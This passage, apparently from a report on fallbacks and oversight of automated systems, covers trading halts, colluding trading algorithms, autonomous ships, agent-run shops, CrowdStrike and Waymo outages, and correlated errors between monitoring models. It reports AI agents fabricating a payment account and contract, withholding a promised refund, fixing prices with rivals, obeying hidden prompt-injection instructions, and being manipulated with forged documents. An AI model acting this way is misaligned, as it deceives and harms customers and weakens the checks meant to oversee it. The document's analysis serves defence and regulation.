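Regulators also changed how exchanges respond to sudden price moves. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute trading halts for individual shares whose price moved 10% in five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. At first the halts covered only shares in the S&P 500. From 2013 they were replaced by a system that blocks trades outside a price band around the recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

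On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares, the bands triggered many trading halts. The E-Mini had already fallen to its 5% limit before US exchanges opened at 9:30 a.m., according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). There were probably 1,278 halts across all securities that day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* places all 1,278 in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, but Markets Media cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in these funds, or about 85% of the day's halts.

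Funds were vulnerable because they rely on traders to keep their prices close to the value of the shares they hold. Traders do this by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Suppose a fund holds ten shares in equal amounts and three of them have stopped trading. If those three could reopen anywhere from 0 to 30% lower, the fund's value is uncertain by up to 9%. Traders who usually earn a tiny fraction of 1% on each trade won't take that risk, so they withdraw. The fund's price can then fall below the value of its holdings until the fund itself stops trading, and it may reopen with few buyers. Some funds traded at sharp discounts that morning, and the SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

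People may also trade differently because they expect a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and an early close after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market closed, which would have made a closure more likely. An AI trader could learn to do the same if selling early brought better results.

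### Why a market can stop and a water supply cannot

Despite these failures, stopping is a better fallback for a market than for most infrastructure. An investor who can't sell a share for five minutes still owns it. US stock exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then reopened. A waterworks, by contrast, can stop only until its reservoirs run low.

Exchanges can also cancel some trades after they are made, whereas a water utility can't take back water it has delivered. In the US, shares and money normally change hands one business day after a trade, so an exchange can often cancel an obviously mistaken trade before then.

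Cancelling trades can cause harm, though. Suppose a firm bought shares at a very low price during the flash crash and sold them elsewhere at a normal price. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold shares it doesn't own. Some firms weighed this risk on 6 May when deciding whether to keep trading. CME Group therefore called for uniform cancellation standards, fixed in advance. Long closures also cause harm, because people and companies may need to sell investments to pay bills or meet other obligations. The safe state is therefore temporary here too, but it usually lasts longer than at a water works.

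### Programs that learn not to compete

The limits in RTS 6 don't depend on how a trading program works, but the testing duties are harder to apply to a program that keeps learning. A firm must test and authorise each "substantial update", but daily learning may change a program's behaviour through many small updates, none of which seems substantial by itself.

Trading programs that learn can also cause harm without placing large or fast orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated programs that trade on private information and found that the programs learned to earn more than competitive profits without communicating. The study is an NBER working paper, which they were revising for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

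A simplified version of their model shows why trading less can be more profitable. Suppose the market expects a share to be worth $100, but two programs have information showing that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

| What the programs do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
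| One competes while the other holds back | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The two programs earn the most together if both limit their buying, but either could earn more for one round by buying extra. Dou and colleagues score the result from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (the profits of a perfect cartel). In this example, average profits of $17,000 would score 0.5. Other investors lose because they sell the share for less, and the price reflects less of the programs' information.

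The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each trade the program updated one number in the table:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

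The programs often chose orders at random at first, but later almost always chose the order with the highest estimate. They reached collusive results in two ways, depending on how much random trading by other people disturbed the price.

When there is little random trading and enough investors do not react to short-term news, each program can infer from the price what the other did. A price of $107.50 instead of $106 shows that one of them bought too much. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price and to trade aggressively after a high one, which made buying too much unprofitable. Economists already knew this strategy from human cartels, but nobody had written it into the programs.

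When there was a lot of random trading, the programs colluded by mistake. If other buyers happened to push the price above the share's true value, a large order lost more than a small one. The program then lowered its estimate of what large orders would earn and stopped placing them, so the estimate was never corrected. A lucky large order had no such lasting effect, because the program kept placing large orders until the estimate fell to a realistic level. Dou and colleagues call this result "artificial stupidity".

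Adding more competing programs reduced both kinds of collusion. Adding random trading weakened the first kind but strengthened the second, so regulators could not remove both just by making prices noisier or more informative.

None of the order limits in RTS 6 would detect this collusion, because the collusive programs place smaller orders than programs that compete, at prices close to the market's. A regulator would have to compare prices over many trades with what the asset later turned out to be worth, much as the cucumber monitor compared several days of growth.

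### Does the result carry over to real markets?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, and the distinction matters legally because courts applying competition law generally look for communication or shared intent. But other investors get the same worse price whatever the behaviour is called, so the objection doesn't show that the effect is harmless.

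A more serious doubt is whether the simulation is realistic. The main experiments had only two programs, using the same method in a market whose basic conditions never changed. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behaviour to stabilise. At one round a second during US trading hours, that would take from more than three years to about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This answers the objection about time, but rival firms would normally train their programs separately, whereas the programs in the experiments learned together from the beginning.

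Economists studying German petrol stations found that profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both had apparently adopted pricing software. This makes it more plausible that algorithms can weaken competition outside a laboratory, although station owners can see their rivals' posted prices and do not have to infer their behaviour from a noisy market.

### Language models as traders

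A language model can trade without long training for the task, because it already has general knowledge and follows instructions. In a 2025 paper, *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira told language models to act as different kinds of investor in a simulated share market. The models followed their assigned strategies consistently, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. He warned that similar prompts could lead many agents to trade in the same direction.

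In a 2025 paper for the US Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic experiments on whether traders follow the crowd, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had, which might reduce bubbles. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, they followed the crowd in cases where that was the best choice. Trading firms should therefore apply the same change control to the wording of instructions as they do to trading code.

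A small trial with real money used a simpler form of containment, a fixed account balance. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave each of six language models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and four of them lost money in about two weeks. One short run is weak evidence of which model trades best. A fixed balance is a useful limit for an agent, as long as it can't borrow or open another account.

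### What financial regulators expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that widespread AI use could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time when markets are under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. It did not present either as a finding about existing systems. In a survey the Bank published with the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024, 75% of the firms that responded used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

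The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, listed firms trading in similar ways among its main concerns in 2024, along with dependence on a few AI suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. Without better data, regulators can't tell whether hundreds of firms are using independent strategies or versions of the same one.

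Existing limits already apply to AI, which is a strong argument that there is less need for new rules to prevent errors like Knight's, since a working limit would have stopped its router whatever technology it used. The argument is weaker for collusion or crowding, where each firm can stay within its limits. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see how AI develops, and called for stress tests designed around AI. To be useful for collusion and crowding, these tests would have to run several firms' models against one another, since every model might pass when tested alone.

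## Autonomous ships and AI agents that buy and sell

AI is entering the trade in goods by moving cargo and by deciding what to buy. Interrupting this trade can be more harmful than pausing trading in a share, because a stopped ship can drift onto rocks and a cancelled food order can leave a hospital kitchen short. Autonomous ships now have a detailed international code, but most of the evidence about buying agents comes from small experiments.

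### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first rules for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships on which software or people ashore take over work that the crew would otherwise do. The code is meant to make these ships as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be.

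A ship's mode of operation describes which functions are autonomous, which people control remotely, and whether anyone is on board. It can differ between functions and between phases of a voyage. A ship might steer itself across open water while an engineer ashore looks after the engines, and then a person might take over the steering for docking. The ship's official record lists who or what performs each function, who supervises it and from where. This is more informative than a single autonomy level for the whole ship.

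Every ship must have one human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever its mode of operation. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Masters can take turns during a voyage, provided each has time to understand the situation before taking command. The navigation system may not use a new or altered voyage plan until the master has approved it. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

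These rules settle who is responsible, but a master ashore may not have time to use the override, just as a grid operator may not have time to use a veto. A ship at 15 knots travels almost 700 metres in 90 seconds. The IMO calls for "ample time" to take over, so designers have to work out how early the alert must come.

A ship has to enter a fallback state, which its designers defined and tested beforehand, when it can no longer operate within its operational envelope, the documented limits on where and how it can sail safely. If fog blinds one camera, for example, but the radar and the other cameras are enough, the ship is only in a degraded state and may continue. If they are not enough, it has to enter the fallback state. If that fails too, a contingency plan applies.

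The Code doesn't prescribe a particular fallback, and no single one would suit every place. Holding position uses up the battery, anchoring works only in fairly shallow water, and stopping in a busy channel endangers other ships. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may therefore need several independent fallback states available at any moment. After a break-in at the control centre, a separate mechanism cuts the centre off, and the ship enters a fallback state unless someone at another secure location can take control.

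The risk assessment has to cover software failures, cyber incidents, single faults and events that could disable several systems at once. The number of independent protective layers should match the risk. When the owner changes the ship or its operation, the affected part of the assessment has to be repeated. IMO gives the example of a control centre approved for one ship that then takes on a second. Developers may test some systems by simulation, but simulation cannot replace full-scale trials.

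The navigation chapter sets no maximum failure rate like the ones for aircraft. The country whose flag the ship flies has to judge whether the evidence shows that the ship is as safe as a conventional one, and two countries could reasonably disagree. Using a neural network to recognise small boats also raises problems that aviation regulators have not yet solved in assuring learned perception.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), a committee meeting in December will re-establish a working group to plan how countries collect experience with it. IMO intends to develop a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. PortNews' *South Korea launches council to shape mandatory IMO autonomous ship rules* gives the same dates and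 describes South Korea's effort to get its own research into the final text.

### Yara Birkeland and its crew

Yara Birkeland, the best-known autonomous cargo ship, still has people on board. The electric container ship carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory in Porsgrunn, Norway, to the port of Brevik. In 2017 its technology supplier, Kongsberg, planned fully autonomous operation for 2020. The ship entered commercial service in 2022 and made its first autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023.

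In its first two years the ship made 175 voyages and carried 21,826 containers, according to Yara, the fertiliser company that owns it. It could leave the quay, make the crossing and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched, but people still moored it by hand. Yara expected the autonomy trial to end in 2024 and later moved the date to early 2026. Knut Midtsian, the company's interface manager for the ship, blamed the delay on technical work that took longer than expected and the lack of regulations to meet.

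Kongsberg reported that Yara Birkeland's crew had fallen from five people to three, with a cut to two planned. By mid-2026, three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. One engineer ashore oversees all three. The article does not name the ships, but Kongsberg ran its trial of this arrangement on Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, so Yara Birkeland probably now carries two people, as Marit does. The navigator is next to move ashore, followed by the captain.

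Moving the crew ashore one role at a time is a sensible way to build evidence, and the engineer was a good first choice because the job was already mostly monitoring automatic systems. The published record is still limited. Yara's account doesn't include the number of autonomous voyages or how often the navigator stepped in. Even if all 175 voyages had been autonomous and accident-free, they would show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1.7% of voyages (3 ÷ 175).

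### Project Vend

*Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a trial in which Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month that spring. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat program. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesalers.

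The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought metal cubes that customers had half-jokingly requested and sold them at a loss. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

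Customers needed no technical skill to manipulate Claudius, which usually agreed when they asked for discounts. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and could see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed, but the research procedure takes little effort and would help a human shopkeeper too.

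A second agent acting as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and had much the same weakness, so its approval was a poor check on Claudius's decisions.

Both agents also favoured fixing a price for onions months ahead, until a member of staff mentioned that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock and used forged board documents to sideline the chief executive. The shop finished more than $1,000 in debt.

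### Magentic Marketplace and later trials

*Magentic Marketplace*, which Microsoft researchers published in late 2025, tests what happens when both buyers and sellers use agents, whereas the customers in Project Vend were people. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents look for a meal or a home repair among 300 business agents. Each customer agent searches a directory, exchanges messages, compares offers and pays. The researchers score the agent by the value of what the customer wanted and got, minus the price.

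The best models came close to the ideal result when the search returned exactly the right businesses, and did clearly worse with ordinary search. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received. The researchers estimate that answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as making a better offer. In a real market, this would reward sellers for investing in speed. A buyer can reduce the bias by having the software hold all offers until a deadline, then show them to the agent together in random order.

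The researchers also had some businesses cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attacks. When the cheating businesses used hidden instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models sent them every payment. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested, so the ranking now matters less than the size of the gap between models. A company can't assume that one agent will resist these attacks because another did.

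Later trials found different faults. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned a record profit in a simulated year of running a vending machine, after being told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It also promised a customer a refund and deliberately did not pay it, and in a version with rival machines it agreed prices with its competitors. A company that judged agents by profit alone would have preferred it to Claudius, which had lost money by being too generous.

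In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded 69 employees' belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People whose agent used a stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model did not notice that they were worse off. In an Andon Labs trial at a tiny café in Stockholm, the agent in charge ordered 6,000 napkins, according to the Associated Press. It also sometimes missed the bakery's deadline, so staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

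### Limits for a wholesaler's agent

The napkins and the missing bread need opposite remedies. Suppose an agent orders stock every evening for a wholesaler that supplies schools and hospitals. It normally spends €40,000 a day, including €6,000 on 500 crates of milk at €12 each. The company sets five limits in its ordering and payment software, where the agent can't change them:

- **Spending cap:** the agent can spend at most €50,000 a day.
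- **Approved suppliers:** it can order only from listed companies and pay only into their listed bank accounts.
- **Second signature:** a person must approve any order that takes a supplier's total for the day above €10,000.
- **Delayed settlement:** payment leaves seven days after delivery.
- **Reversible orders:** suppliers accept cancellations until 8 p.m.

| Error | What can stop it | Why other limits miss it |
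|---|---|---|
| 5,000 crates of milk instead of 500 | Spending cap or second signature | The supplier is genuine |
| 1,000 crates instead of 500 | Second signature | The day's total is only €46,000 |
| A forged invoice for €3,000 | Approved bank accounts | The amount is small |
| The dairy delivers 300 crates and bills for 500 | Delayed settlement, if someone compares the bill with the delivery | The order itself was correct |
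| A normal milk order on the eve of a school holiday | Cancellation before 8 p.m., if someone notices | Size, price and supplier are all normal |
| €15 a crate instead of €12 | None of the five | The order costs only €7,500 |
| No milk at all | None of the five | There is no order to check |

The second-signature requirement has to apply to the supplier's daily total, since the agent could otherwise order 500 crates twice without anyone's approval. The signature also has to come through a channel that neither the agent nor its customers can write to, because reporters easily forged documents for the newsroom shop. Delayed settlement protects the company's cash but not its cold store, since if 500 unwanted crates arrive, the milk spoils even if the company hasn't paid for it.

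The high price costs an extra €1,500 a day, or €390,000 over a year of 260 working days. A sixth limit, blocking prices more than, say, 10% above the recent average, would prevent this. It would also block legitimate orders during a real shortage, so a person needs to be able to raise the limit quickly.

A cap on payments also doesn't limit what the agent can promise. If it e-mails the dairy to accept 500 crates a day for a year, it commits the company to about €2.2 million, even though it spends nothing that evening. Companies can't count on escaping such promises. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its chatbot had given about a refund. The wholesaler should therefore limit the length and total value of contracts, and tell suppliers in writing that only its numbered order forms are valid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) lets the seller and the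 payment company make a similar check on payments by verifying digitally signed limits.

### When the agent fails to buy

The opposite error needs a check on stock. Suppose milk ordered on Monday evening arrives on Wednesday morning. If the agent skips Monday, the next chance is Tuesday evening, for delivery on Thursday. Monday's stock therefore has to last through Tuesday and Wednesday. With 300 crates in reserve for busy days, the wholesaler needs

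2 × 500 + 300 = 1,300 crates

in the store or on the way. If it has 900 on Monday evening and orders nothing, it has 400 left on Tuesday evening and runs 100 short on Wednesday. If the agent skips Tuesday as well, there is no milk on Thursday.

A simple program can make this calculation at 5 p.m. and place the usual order if the agent hasn't done so by 6 p.m. This is a fallback in the same sense as a ship's, and it keeps working if the agent crashes. The program needs its own stock count, because an agent that wrongly treats the store as full may have written that error into the shared records.

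Some of the limits can cause a shortage. If the agent buys everything else first on a busy day, the spending cap may block the milk order. If an order needs a signature at 5.50 p.m. and the buyer has gone home, it may miss the deadline. The company could reserve part of the budget for essential goods. When nobody answers a request for approval, it could let the usual quantity go ahead and hold back only the excess. Stopping every order, as a trading firm's kill function does, would be wrong unless the fallback takes over the buying.

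### What small shops can show about supply chains

Shop trials are an inexpensive way to discover kinds of error, and trials in real shops reveal problems that a simulation's designers might not think of. They are much weaker evidence of how often errors happen. Many of Claudius's customers were trying to fool it for fun, which ordinary customers rarely do, while a criminal would have more to gain and might be more patient. Nobody is harmed when an office shop runs out of snacks, so there is also little pressure to measure missed orders.

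One shop also can't show how orders affect companies further up the chain. Suppose shops' total sales rise from 500 crates a day to 550, and every company keeps three days' stock. The shops order 700 crates: 550 to cover sales and 150 to enlarge their stock. If the wholesaler takes 700 as the new daily demand, it orders 1,300 from the dairy, including 600 to enlarge its own stock. A 10% rise in sales has become a 160% rise in orders to the dairy, and those orders will fall sharply once the stocks are full.

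Economists call this the bullwhip effect, and human buyers cause it too. Agents that reorder every hour could make the swings faster, or reduce them by forecasting better. Requiring a second signature might not help, because the person asked to approve 1,300 crates would see that customers really had ordered 700. The wholesaler would do better to give its agent the shops' sales figures along with their orders.

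## Failures shared by many operators

If one wholesaler's ordering agent fails, schools and hospitals can buy their milk elsewhere for a few days. They can't if the other wholesalers use the same agent and it fails for all of them at once. That would be a common-cause failure, as would a programming error shared by all four protection channels at Sizewell B.

Average failure rates do not show the risk of many operators failing at once. Suppose 1,000 waterworks each lose their AI controller on one day in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, about one works a day has to dose chemicals by hand, and the supplier can send an engineer. If every failure comes from a bad update by a shared supplier, all 1,000 works lose their controllers on the same day, about once every three years on average, and they all need an engineer.

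### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that large organisations install on most of their computers. On 19 July 2024 an update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of computers they relied on.

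Falcon runs in the core of the operating system and receives frequent small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field and the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a comparison in that field, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

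CrowdStrike had several checks, but they all missed the same fault. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in the last field. The program that validated new files was written on the assumption that 21 values would arrive, as the rule's definition specified. An external certification scheme tested each release of Falcon, but only with the files that existed at the time. Changing an AI agent's instructions or reference documents without repeating its tests leaves the same gap in testing.

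CrowdStrike also sent the file to customers without a staged rollout. It withdrew the file in less than 90 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

CrowdStrike now checks the number of values, tests every field, and tries out each new file in the component that will read it. It also releases files to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers choose when and where to accept them.

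### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

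Waymo first withheld the number of stopped cars as confidential, then disclosed it in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to Waymo (2026), some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars.

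*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire crew, and one public transport vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

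Most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The cars still had to park or return to a depot, presumably past more dark traffic signals. The blackout had also hit some of Waymo's facilities by about 3 p.m.

Waymo described the event as a novel challenge, which is fair with regard to its scale, but the hotline had already proved weak in an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars.

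Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable safe state for a single self-driving car at a junction where the traffic lights are out. When many cars do it in the same district, they block ambulances. They also block one another, as Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out, so freeing one car may achieve nothing if another is in its way. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for the whole fleet, such as parking away from junctions and emergency routes while the cars can still move.

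Many vehicles can also fail at once without a power cut. On 31 March 2026, over 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police blamed an unspecified "system failure". China then suspended new licences for such vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

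### How many people the fallback needs

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be plenty if the cars need help at different times, but it can quickly become too few if many need help at once.

Suppose 800 cars share 10 remote workers, who take one minute per request. On a normal day each car asks once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour, and the team can answer 600. In a blackout each car asks after every 15 minutes of driving, so the requests start at 3,200 an hour. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then only 150 cars are moving. The table compares this with two remedies:

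| Arrangement in the blackout | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 workers, one request per 15 minutes of driving | 150 | 650 | 65 minutes |
| 20 workers, same requests | 300 | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 10 workers, one request per hour of driving | 600 | 200 | 20 minutes |

Avoiding a queue altogether would take about 50 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo has mainly reduced the number of requests instead, which is cheaper. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars need less confirmation there, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. However, this means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Neither of Waymo's accounts of the blackout includes how often the remote workers had corrected a car, so it is hard to judge how much protection is lost.

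Regulators have concentrated on response times. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The announcement also covers licences and training for remote staff but mentions no minimum number of staff. A state bill, SB 1246, would set ratios of staff to cars, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). The table suggests that a ratio is of little use unless the regulator also asks how many requests each car will send on the worst day.

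San Francisco asked for more than this, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, after staff asked for Waymo's procedures during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys. The staff ruled that this objection was outside their review because another agency is responsible for whether the cars drive safely.

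### Two monitors that share a weakness

A shared cause does similar damage to supposedly independent protection layers inside a single plant. Suppose two monitors watch the same process and each misses 1 hazard in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that always affects both, such as a sensor they share. These shared misses make up 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of hazards. The remaining misses, 0.009 for each monitor, still coincide only by chance:

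0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108.

Together, the two monitors now miss about 1 hazard in 925, which is about 11 times as many as multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third monitor with the same weakness would only reduce the miss rate to 1 in 999, whereas three independent monitors would miss 1 in a million.

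Reliability engineers call the shared fraction (here a tenth) the beta factor. Halving it would reduce joint misses to about 1 in 1,700, a much larger gain than the third monitor provides. But engineers usually have to estimate the factor by judgement, because joint failures are rare.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this shared fraction for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong,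 as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The models in that comparison are now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

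Some of this agreement arises because a wrong answer is tempting or because the test itself is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer and attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrected for tempting answers in a study of 38 models and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. The excess was about half as large for the pairs of models whose writing differed most in structure, so choosing models carefully seems to reduce shared errors.

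*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) turns such correlations into a number of independent forecasters. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the formula is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Ten copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2.

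These results matter for any company that uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, each decision has three wrong options, and the company investigates only when the models disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 decisions and would choose the same wrong option on about 3 of those, which the company would miss. If difficult cases make both wrong on 50 decisions (an invented figure), and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of these, the company would miss 30.

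The second model still catches 70 of the first one's 100 errors, so it may be well worth its price. But the company can't count it as an independent layer, or use it alone to measure how good the first model is. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their answers as correct when it makes the same mistake. A different kind of check, such as a power-flow calculation or a thermometer in the milk, is less likely to share the model's errors.

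### What the defences cost

Staged updates are probably the cheapest defence. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The first group also has to run long enough for faults to appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 machine-hours, a company needs about 30,000 machine-hours, or 1,000 machines running for 30 hours. For security software, this wait leaves the other machines without protection against the new attack that the update is meant to stop.

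A staged update can't reveal a fault that appears only under rare conditions. Waymo could have tried its confirmation rule on a few cars for months without encountering a blackout large enough to overwhelm the staff. Companies have to create such conditions deliberately, in a simulator or an exercise.

Using different suppliers limits how many sites one bad update can reach. A region split evenly between two suppliers would lose half its controllers instead of all of them, which helps if the other half has spare capacity. But operators have to pay for two sets of tests, training and spare parts, and attackers have more products to probe. The suppliers may also depend on the same cloud service or underlying model. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise at that level can affect otherwise unconnected organisations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of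 independence, and recommends measuring the correlation between systems again whenever a supplier updates its model.

Offline operation protects a site against the loss of a network, a data centre or a remote help desk, but not against a bad file that has already arrived. The site needs its own computer, a recent copy of the model or a simpler controller, and staff who can maintain them without the supplier. Operators also have to test the arrangement by disconnecting the link from time to time, because a system that is supposed to work offline may need a password server elsewhere.

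### Whether people can still take over

The last defence is to run the plant by hand. Some evidence on how well people keep such skills comes from pilots and doctors. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off the automation in stages. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising failed instruments.

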